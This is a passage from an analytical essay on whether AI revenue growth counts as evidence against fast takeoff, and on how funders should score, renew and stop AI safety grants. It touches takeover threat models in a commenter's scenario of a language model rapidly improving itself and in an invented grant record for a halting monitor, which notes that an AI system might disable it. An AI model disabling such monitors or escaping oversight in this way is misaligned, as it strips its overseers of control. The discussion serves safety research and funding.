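### Does fast takeoff predict anything about today's AI?

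Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a more brain-like method, objected that Christiano had made up a forecast for his opponents. Byrnes doesn't regard language models as an early form of the AI he worries about, so to him Christiano was asking how much money some other kind of software would make. He thought believing in fast takeoff implied no answer to that question. Christiano had treated the lack of an answer as a forecast spread evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion.

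Byrnes compared this to a mistake in physics. Nobody can work out the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from the law of conservation of energy. It would be silly to conclude that the law implicitly predicts a half-life somewhere between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, and then to trust the law less once someone measures it. A physicist would predict the half-life from other knowledge about atomic nuclei. Byrnes said he would predict AI revenue in the same way, from what the systems can do and how big their markets are. If his prediction was wrong, he would revise those beliefs and keep his view of fast takeoff unchanged.

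Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed limits what earlier AI can do. If the AI that Byrnes sets aside transforms the world first, then takeoff was slow, whatever arrives afterwards. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must therefore expect earlier AI to stay below some level of impact, perhaps $10 trillion a year. They can spread their probability below that level however they like. If they put all of it between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, revenue of $131 billion doesn't count against them, but a rise from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would rule out their prediction entirely. Christiano asked what principle would make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

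Byrnes suggested that AI short of general intelligence might become about as important as the internet or the car and then level off. He mostly expected language models to plateau where they assist skilled people without replacing them, although he said he could be totally wrong. People can score this forecast, and it gives Christiano much of what he asked for.

Byrnes's best argument was that the climb from $10 million to $1 billion should not count, because it was bound to happen under either hypothesis. He thought nobody reasonable would have predicted that AI short of general intelligence could never earn $1 billion a year, since the translation industry earns about $60 billion a year and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. Starting the range at $1 billion leaves four factors of ten and lowers today's ratio from 3.2 to 2.1. With the top at $100 trillion,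 the ratio falls to 1.7.

He admitted that he was guessing what had been obvious in the past without checking what people said at the time, and hindsight bias makes such guesses unreliable. Christiano didn't think it had been obvious that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. But Byrnes's argument shows that the calculation depends more on the assumed range than on the revenue figures, because moving the bottom of the range to $1 billion changes the ratio more than doubling today's revenue would.

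Byrnes's physics analogy works for a theory of how intelligence could increase suddenly, because the earnings of language models are weak evidence about whether a brain-like method would improve abruptly. It doesn't work for a forecast of fast takeoff, which also requires the sudden increase to come before other AI transforms the economy. Every large rise in revenue makes that less likely.

### How much a small ratio should change anyone's mind

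In 2025 Byrnes complained that most AI safety researchers regarded his scenario as extraordinarily unlikely or "already falsified". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that there was some evidence against it but that it had not been falsified. Byrnes's view implied almost nothing about investment or the economic impact of earlier AI, and Yudkowsky had expected little impact. The slower view implied massive investment, which then happened. Greenblatt estimated that this evidence favored the slower view by about 2 to 1, and said it would make little difference to someone who had been very confident.

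Multiplying his 2 to 1 by Christiano's 3.2 to 1 would mostly count the same evidence twice, because investment and revenue rose together and for largely the same reasons. The two estimates are also closer than they look, because AI revenue was much lower in 2025. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue has nearly tripled in a year, and Anthropic's has grown about twelvefold, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Those growth figures imply that the two companies together were earning at a rate of roughly $19 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. At that level, Christiano's formula gives 2.2 to 1.

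The effect of such a ratio depends on where a person starts.

| Chance of fast takeoff before the evidence | After 2 to 1 against | After 3.2 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% |

A commenter used this point to defend Yudkowsky, who Christiano thought was not admitting that the evidence counted against him. The commenter said Yudkowsky divides mental work into a weak kind, which can be useful but levels off, and a strong kind, which grows into general intelligence. On this view, revenue from the weak kind is weak evidence of when the strong kind will appear. Yudkowsky could accept a ratio of 4 to 1 and still think fast takeoff was by far the most likely outcome, so there is no reason to expect him to sound different.

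Christiano thought a factor of two was about as much evidence as people usually get when comparing two realistic views of a messy subject. Ten factors of two bring someone from 99.9% down to about 50%, so a person who ignores a couple of them every few years will never change their mind. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had been condescending about people who gave only a 50% chance that the response to covid would be as inept as it was, which was also an error of a factor of two.

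The table supports the commenter's view of what Yudkowsky should now believe and Christiano's view of what Yudkowsky should say. Someone who started at 99% can reasonably still be near 97%, but they should record the drop, because several more like it would add up to a large change. If they never mention such evidence, outsiders can't tell whether they are counting it or ignoring it.

Greenblatt's probabilities vary widely between kinds of sudden progress. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team using less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. He said he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who think it more likely. He gave about 10% to a jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to one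 happening at any time before extremely capable superintelligence. The first scenario is Byrnes's kind of fast takeoff, while the other two could happen inside a large company after years of rising revenue.

### Why waiting counts against only one side

A defender of fast takeoff may think Christiano's calculation is unfair, since every rise in revenue counts against fast takeoff and ordinary growth could never support it. Christiano acknowledged this and explained it with two imaginary forecasters. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1. Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any time between 0 and 1. As time passes and the world doesn't end, Bob's view becomes less likely compared with Alice's.

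Bob represents fast takeoff, which could begin at almost any level of revenue, and Alice represents slow takeoff, which begins only after revenue has become enormous. Halfway through, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in Alice's favor, because she had been certain of getting this far and Bob had given it a 50% chance. At time 0.9, the ratio is 10 to 1.

The rule is still fair to Bob, because he loses only a little credibility for each stretch of time the world survives, and he would have been proved right if it had ended. Suppose an observer starts by giving each forecaster a 50% chance of being right. There is then a 25% chance that the world ends in the first half, which would prove Bob right and Alice wrong, and a 75% chance that it doesn't, which would lower Bob's chance of being right to one third. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, Bob's average chance of being right is 0.25 × 1 +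 0.75 × 1/3, or 50%, the same as at the start.

In the case of AI, the event that would win Bob's bet might kill everyone, so anyone looking back will see only his losses. Survivors can still use the years without a catastrophe as evidence, for the reasons Thomas gave in reply to the anthropic shadow argument. But they shouldn't take Bob's long losing record as a sign of poor judgment, since he would have the same record until the catastrophe even if he were right.

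Bob could fairly complain if Alice had chosen his probabilities for him, and Byrnes said Christiano had done this to people who expect fast takeoff. Christiano answered that if people won't state what their view predicts, he has to work it out himself to learn anything from events. That is reasonable, but it means the 3.2 to 1 ratio measures the evidence against Christiano's version of fast takeoff. Anyone who expects fast takeoff and publishes different probabilities in advance should get a separate calculation.

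Another commenter pointed out that the same evidence favours anyone who didn't expect general AI by now, including people who think it is impossible. The ratio compares only fast takeoff and slow takeoff. If language models stop improving and revenue levels off at a few hundred billion dollars, slow takeoff won't have happened, even though the evidence favours it over fast takeoff.

### When a good bet becomes one to stop

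A funder deciding whether to renew a grant needs to compare these ratios with the point at which another project becomes better. In the running example, the fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff projects are worth the same when

p × 0.02 = (1 − p) × 0.001,

where p is the probability of fast takeoff, and 0.02 and 0.001 are the effects of the two projects in their own scenarios. This gives p = 0.001 ÷ 0.021, or about 4.8%, which is odds of 1 to 20. The funder started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence of 20 ÷ 9, or about 2.2 to 1, is therefore enough to make the slow-takeoff project better.

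| How the funder reads the evidence | Ratio against fast takeoff | Chance left from 10% | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's 2025 estimate | 2.0 | 5.3% | Fast takeoff |
| Revenue, with a range of $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 | 5.0% | Fast takeoff |
| Revenue, with a range of $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 | 4.4% | Slow takeoff |
| Revenue, with a range of $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.2 | 3.4% | Slow takeoff |

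The original grant was worth making at 10%. On the last two readings, renewing it would be wrong, even though the first decision was sound and fast takeoff remains possible. A critic who says the funder should never have paid for the work, and a funder who renews it because the first decision was sound, both fail to judge the two decisions separately.

The date of the 10% estimate also matters. If the funder made it before AI earned $10 million a year, the full 3.2 to 1 applies. A funder who made it in 2023 already knew that AI was earning about $1 billion a year without a takeoff, and should count only what has happened since, because the full ratio would count the earlier years twice. Four of Christiano's six factors of ten remained in 2023 and 1.88 remain now, which gives a ratio of 2.1 to 1 and lowers the estimate from 10% to 5.0%. That is just high enough for this funder to continue.

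A funder who initially gave fast takeoff a 10% chance and accepted Christiano's original range would have reached the break-even point when AI revenue passed about $20 billion a year, probably in late 2025. If the top of the range were $100 trillion, that funder would switch at about $71 billion. A funder who started at one in three would need 10-to-1 evidence against fast takeoff before switching, which under the original range would require revenue of about $2.5 trillion. Two careful funders can therefore make opposite decisions about the same project based on the same revenue.

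None of these funders would lose much by choosing wrongly at present. At 3.4%, the fast-takeoff project has an expected value of about 0.0007 and the slow-takeoff project about 0.001. At 5.3%, the fast-takeoff project is ahead by about 0.0001. Replacing a trained team could easily cost more than such a difference. If the assumed effect of the fast-takeoff work were 1 percentage point instead of 2, the break-even probability would rise to about 9%, and every reading in the table would be a reason to stop that work.

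The calculation applies directly only to work that needs a world little changed by earlier AI. Byrnes gave two reasons to care whether takeoff is slow. If it is, researchers may see smaller failures that resemble the catastrophic ones, and the world may change so much that today's plans no longer make sense. He thought language models could become as important as the internet without either happening. If so, a project could keep most of its value even if revenue reached a level that counts as strong evidence for slow takeoff under Christiano's formula.

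One commenter described how a sudden jump could follow high revenue. A future language model, with human help, might search published neuroscience for methods that could improve it, add enough of them to become much better at the search, and then improve itself over a few days. The companies selling the model could already have been earning hundreds of billions of dollars. A project on controlling such a jump would still be useful in that case, so its funder shouldn't apply the full 3.2 to 1. The commenter guessed that a model around GPT-5's level might be able to do this. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2 without any such jump, which is stronger evidence against the commenter's timing than against the scenario itself.

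Researchers' plans can also depend less on takeoff than their forecasts suggest. Byrnes said his daily work wouldn't change much if he were wrong about language models, because he expected the most dangerous systems built around them to behave like the agents he studies. Greenblatt said most of his work assumed only that people can train AI systems and that takeoff will be relatively slow. Evidence about revenue could therefore change Byrnes's predictions without changing what he should work on.

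### Observations that would settle the question

If AI revenue reached $1 trillion a year, Christiano's formula would give odds of 6 to 1 against fast takeoff, or 3.5 to 1 with the higher upper limit. A funder who started with a 10% probability of fast takeoff would then be at 1.8% or 3.1%, and should stop funding the bet in either case. Revenue would reach $1 trillion in about three years if it doubled every year from $131 billion. Recent growth has been uneven. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, down from more than 140% in the second, and OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed in October and November.

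Under Christiano's original range, reaching $10 trillion would rule out fast takeoff. He thought that fast takeoff would by then be considerably less feasible even for someone who put the limit at $100 trillion, because the world would probably have changed a lot and prepared for AI. His doubling test, which uses world output, could settle the matter more formally.

At any time, an AI system could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks while world output was still growing at its usual rate. Yudkowsky and Byrnes would then have been right, and the earlier evidence against them from rising revenue would no longer matter. Judges should also move a long way towards fast takeoff if one company made several years' worth of progress in a month because of a new idea instead of more computing power, even if nothing terrible followed.

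If language models stopped improving, that would support Byrnes's version in particular. One commenter on Greenblatt's reply argued that growth in computing power must slow by about 2030 and that easily available training data will run short around the same time. If language models haven't come close to fully automating AI research by 2030 to 2032, he would take that as very strong evidence that progress needs a new method. He expected takeoff to be somewhat faster under a new method, but he also expected its early versions to be poor and to improve gradually.

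Byrnes says the new method would invent useful concepts that no person has thought of, notice and resolve contradictions among its beliefs, and remember the results permanently. Language models do a little of this, but he thinks they would eventually go wrong if they kept repeating the process. He finds it plausible that radically superhuman AI will arrive a couple of years or less after people widely know how to build a stable version. If developers build such systems and then spend five or ten years improving them gradually, he will have been wrong about the speed, regardless of how much language models earn in the meantime.

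## Choosing a standard for learning, funding and trust

When the funder in the running example stops paying for work on fast takeoff, it still has to decide what to learn from the grant, whether to back the same researchers again, whether to reward what they did, and how much power to trust them with. Neither the ex ante score nor the ex post score is right for all of these decisions.

A team needs both scores to learn. Reviewing the original reasoning helps it find faults in how it decides, and the result helps it correct its beliefs about the world. If a team chose a theory for good reasons and nobody ever used it, the team may have no reason to change how it chooses, but it should now expect similar theories to go unused. Sam Marks of Anthropic applied this to himself in the comments on *What just happened?*. He said he was following much the same policy as Christiano and other earlier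 alignment researchers, and that he should drop it if their work had made things worse, though he wasn't convinced that it had. His reasoning holds even if Christiano judged well in 2017, because Marks is choosing now and can expect the same policy to have similar effects.

Funders should score each new grant on what they know when they decide on it. Past results matter only as evidence of how well the new work will go, so a team's failure to hire staff or finish its software should count against it more than the failure of a project that was known to be unlikely to succeed.

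Rewards and trust are harder to settle, because people who know how others will judge them may start to behave differently.

### Accountability for process and for outcomes

Process accountability means people have to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability means they answer only for the result. These roughly match the ex ante and ex post scores. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, trace the distinction to a 1999 review by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock. They also report that reviews from that period found that accountability often made people more careful with information, but sometimes had no effect or made them perform worse.

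Many researchers came to prefer process accountability. In a 1992 experiment, people held accountable for outcomes became more committed to sunk costs, meaning they kept investing in something because they had already invested in it. This should worry funders of long research programmes, since a team that needs a success may carry on with a hopeless project. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews the evidence for process accountability and then points out its blind spots.

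Later tests gave mixed results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability helped in simple tasks but not in complex ones. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found no effect on accuracy or strategy in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Choosing a research bet is more like the complex tasks, so these results give little reason to think that making researchers explain how they choose will improve their choices.

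In a much longer test, Chang and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Over ten months, the forecasters were given up to 137 questions on world affairs, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone received the same training. The outcome group's scores depended only on accuracy. In the process group, half of the score came from habits linked to accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons. The hybrid group's scores gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

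The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and calculated Brier scores. Lower scores are better, and the scale runs from 0 to 2, twice as wide as the one used for Dana's forecasts.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The difference between outcome and process accountability was small (d = 0.23), though it grew over time. But the reasons that process-accountable forecasters wrote down did more to improve other people's forecasts. In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability did much worse than outcome-accountable ones, scoring 0.411 against 0.282. Chang and colleagues say they did not assign people to the no-accountability group at random, and that group also got no feedback, so accountability may not explain the gap.

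Forecasters in the outcome group received an accuracy score about three times a month. Someone who bets on fast takeoff may never receive one, so the advantage of outcome accountability probably doesn't apply to the bet itself, though it could apply to forecasts that resolve within a year or two. The finding about shared reasons applies more widely, because a colleague can use a written argument long before anyone knows whether it was right.

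People may also choose whichever standard gives them the answer they want. Big Think describes a study by Tetlock and colleagues in which conservatives often preferred to judge by outcomes and liberals by process. Either group could switch when the other standard suited its politics. AI safety researchers could easily do the same, excusing their friends' failures as good bets while judging their rivals by results. An organisation can prevent this by choosing the standard before it knows the result.

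### How funders have scored their grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has published one of the most detailed checks of a funder's forecasts. Its staff can add predictions to grant write-ups, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these predictions. About 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

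| Stated confidence | Predictions that came true | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 20 of 73 | 27% |
| 50–60% | 64 of 100 | 64% |
| 70–80% | 65 of 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 of 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 of 8 | 63% |

Staff were fairly well calibrated except when they felt almost certain. There were only eight of these near-certain predictions, but if such predictions came true 95% of the time, three or more out of eight would fail only about 0.6% of the time.

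The average Brier score was 0.217, on the scale from 0 to 1. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored about 0.250. The score breaks down as

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty of the events.

Resolution, which measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't, was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. With an uncertainty of about 0.250, that leaves a miscalibration of only about 0.004. Staff therefore had a good sense of how much they knew but could not predict very well which projects would succeed. Prieto thinks resolution may be low because staff usually spend only seconds or minutes on a forecast, and he is unsure whether more effort would be worthwhile.

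The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and the scored predictions were not a random sample. Another 57 predictions had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false. More importantly, accurate forecasts don't show that a grant changed anything. An investigator who funded only projects that would have happened anyway could still be perfectly calibrated. One reason Open Philanthropy gave for scoring forecasts was that it might never find out whether its grants had caused the successes.

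The charity evaluator GiveWell has since done a similar review. Of the 660 forecasts it had made about grants between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. It called its score reasonable but said it still had a lot of work to do.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small, speculative grants, often to individuals. Nuño Sempere, who had proposed Shapley values for dividing credit, looked at what grantees from two of its rounds had produced. *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) lists the 21 grantees from one of those rounds and gives some of the reasoning behind the choices. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere searched briefly online for each grantee and rated 23 grants, leaving out five others because of a possible conflict of interest.

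| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The success rate depends on how one counts the six grants in the last row, which left little trace. Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48%, or 65% if those six are excluded. Weighted by money, with the six included, the rate is 41%. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

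Sempere's ratings also depend on what someone expected in 2018 or 2019. He sometimes found the fund's reasoning opaque, and a reviewer who guesses two years later what those expectations were is open to hindsight bias. Even a clear success could be hard to interpret. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. That beat expectations, but Sempere noted that the value probably depends on whether viewers become researchers or donors, which is hard to measure.

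He put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The ratings can't show whether it was, because a careless fund could have the same success rate. He kept most of the individual assessments private, partly because he thought most grantees had taken risky bets with a high expected value and that public criticism might hurt them unfairly. That was considerate, but it means outsiders can't check his ratings.

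### Paying for work after it succeeds

Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved valuable. Backers pay for the project at the start and collect the reward if it succeeds. This is attractive because recognising a success is easier than predicting one, and because people without credentials or connections can earn money for good work. Something similar already happens informally. Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were more successful. He thought this suggested a model in which people work for free until they have shown they can do the work, and then get paid. He noted that the model has trade-offs. An obvious one is that it excludes people who can't afford to work for free.

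The flaw is that backers share in the successes but not in the harm. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 150 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25.

If a retroactive funder pays 100 units for a success and nothing for a failure, backers of a project with a 0.5 chance of success can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50 units. They will pay up to 50 units to start the project even if the world would be better off without it. In AI safety, the harm could be faster progress towards dangerous systems, which the backers would not have to pay for.

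One proposed fix is to cap the payment at the project's expected value at the start. This project's expected value was negative, so its backers would get nothing even if it succeeded and would have no reason to start it.

The fix depends on someone estimating the project's ex ante value after it has succeeded, when hindsight bias is strongest. The project breaks even at a 60% chance of success, and a hindsight effect as large as the average in Fischhoff's experiments would raise a judge's estimate from 50% to just above 60%. A judge who came to believe that the chance had been 70% would value the project at +25. After a success, the 150 units of harm are also only hypothetical. The project's own team knows the most about that danger, and it is the team that is asking for payment.

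A strict cap can also underpay good projects. A project with a 50% chance of +100 and a 50% chance of −20 is worth 40 ex ante. Suppose it costs 30 to run. If the funder pays 40 for a success and nothing for a failure, backers can expect only 20, so they won't start it. To give them an expected 40, the funder would have to either pay 80 for a success, which breaks the cap, or pay 40 whatever happens, which amounts to an ordinary grant paid late.

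Every potential funder also has to follow the cap. If backers of the harmful project think there is a 20% chance that some careless donor will pay 100 for a success, they can still expect 10. One participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* suggested giving negative credit for harmful work, much as a government taxes pollution. Backers would then take some of the harm into account, if they care about their reputation or need money from the same funders again.

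Retroactive funding works poorly for unresolved bets. Work on fast takeoff would earn nothing in the nine cases out of ten where takeoff is slow. Backers would prefer projects with quick, visible results, which already attract money most easily. Retroactive funding is most useful for outputs such as software, datasets and explanations, which can do little harm and where people can see within a few years whether anyone used them.

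### Deciding whom to trust with power

Ngo ends his essay by proposing that people in the field who make complicated decisions publish their cruxes, the beliefs that would change the decision if they proved false. He wants them to then admit when events disprove one of those beliefs, or say publicly that the decision now rests on something else. He prefers statements by individuals because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement. For example, he argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded much better when the company began advancing them.

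This proposal is useful even to people who reject the rest of Ngo's argument, because it gives later judges a document written before the result was known. Its weakness is that it puts honest people at a disadvantage to evasive ones. A leader who publishes five cruxes may have to admit to two mistakes that nobody could have caught without the list. Funders could reduce this disadvantage by asking everyone they support for the same list and treating a blank one as a bad sign.

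Ngo's second standard is harsher. He uses "pessimization" for the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals, and argues that neither people who show it nor communities that fail to hold them to account can be trusted with great power. He wants individuals, rather than a tribunal, to ask for honest public conversations about what happened and to use the answers in deciding whom to work for, fund and associate with. His charge is that people who said they would advance alignment ahead of capabilities did the reverse, though he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

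This is an ex post standard, and a few results seldom justify a firm verdict on anyone's judgment. But a result far too weak to justify blaming someone can still justify refusing them power, because misplaced trust can do much more harm than well-placed trust does good. Suppose putting someone in charge of an important organisation would do 10 units of good if their judgment is reliable and 100 units of harm if it isn't. The appointment is worth making only if the chance that they are reliable is above 100 ÷ 110, or about 91%. If that chance starts at 95%, a bad result that is twice as likely if their judgment is unreliable lowers it to 90.5%, and the appointment is no longer worth making. For a grant that would do 10 units of good or 2 of harm, the threshold is only 17%, so the same result wouldn't change the decision.

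One commenter argued that, in ordinary usage, people pessimize a goal only if they leave it worse off than if they had done nothing. Animal welfare would be further along if every effective altruist had worked on it, but that doesn't mean the movement harmed animals by also working on other things. The participant who thought the alignment community had passed over better alternatives accepted this point, but called it an "amber flag" that the community's aim had moved towards getting the right people into power. A dated list of cruxes would show whether people announced that change or made it quietly.

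Establishing a tendency also takes more than one case. Ngo's evidence comes from three companies, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, where alignment researchers helped build and improve large language models. But some people and many arguments moved between the companies. If the average correlation between the three is 0.7, the formula for the effective number of bets gives 3 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25, which is close to a single result.

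Jan Kulveit objected that the standard would reward the wrong people. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left, and used the attention to warn about the company and the technology. Kulveit pointed out that someone with even more foresight would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of them. Another commenter added that outsiders usually can't tell people who refused to join an AI company from people who couldn't have got a job there. Marks argued more generally that retrospectives favour action because its effects are easier to see than those of holding back.

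Kulveit also doubted that most people can keep turning down money and status. He expected their beliefs to drift until the rewarding choice seemed harmless, and he preferred changing the incentives to asking for sacrifice. Ngo replied that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, and that groups that give people credit for refusing job offers would do better in the long run even if they stayed small. He agreed that readers should be more sceptical of him, since he recommends sacrifice while having money and prestige he gained at OpenAI.

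The most practical objection is that someone will hold the power anyway. One commenter argued that someone will build AI regardless, so it is better if those people worry about catastrophe. If that is right, the 91% threshold is the wrong test, because the alternative to an unreliable candidate may be a worse one. Ngo answered that the field has been far too ready to accept people's statements of concern as evidence of how they will act. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest comparing candidates by what they did when their stated concern conflicted with their interests. This still judges candidates by past behaviour, but it depends less on luck than judging them by results.

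### A record for a new bet

All of these standards work better when people write down their reasons before making a bet. What they write has to be precise. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts over ten years or more had been, but learned little, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to score. The one-page record below is for an invented project.

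| Entry | Written on 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Bet | $600,000 over two years for three researchers to build a monitor that halts an AI system if its abilities jump between tests |
| Decisive scenario | Before the end of 2032, an AI system makes two years' worth of ordinary progress within a month |
| Probability | 10% (defensible range: 5% to 20%) |
| Value if the scenario comes | Raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.05 percentage points, after allowing for developers who take more risks because they trust the monitor |
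| Value if it doesn't | 0.001 points, because the monitor may catch ordinary faults |
| Best alternative | The same team tests existing oversight methods: 0.001 points if the scenario comes, 0.004 if it doesn't |
| Main crux | Tests will reveal a jump before the system can disable the monitor |
| Early forecast | 70% chance that an outside group will have run the monitor on its own model by the review date |
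| Stopping condition | No outside group has run the monitor by the review date, or the probability of the scenario has fallen below 6% |
| Review | 1 February 2028, by someone who did not recommend the grant |

The monitor has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0059 percentage points, compared with 0.0037 for the alternative. The two are equal when the scenario has a probability of about 5.8%, so the stopping condition uses 6%. Since 5.8% is within the defensible range, the record also shows that the decision is close. The weakest number is the 0.05 for the monitor's effect in the scenario, which nobody can measure. If the true effect is below about 0.028, the funder should have chosen the alternative.

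Suppose that by February 2028 the team has done what it promised and two outside groups have run the monitor, as forecast early on, but a year of steady progress has lowered the reviewer's probability for the scenario to 4%. The reviewer should end the grant, because the alternative is now worth 0.0039 and the monitor only 0.0030. The team can truthfully tell its next funder that it delivered the work and that the project ended because the scenario had become less likely. If an AI system does make the jump in 2030, a judge can look up why the funder stopped and decide whether 4% was a sensible estimate in 2028.
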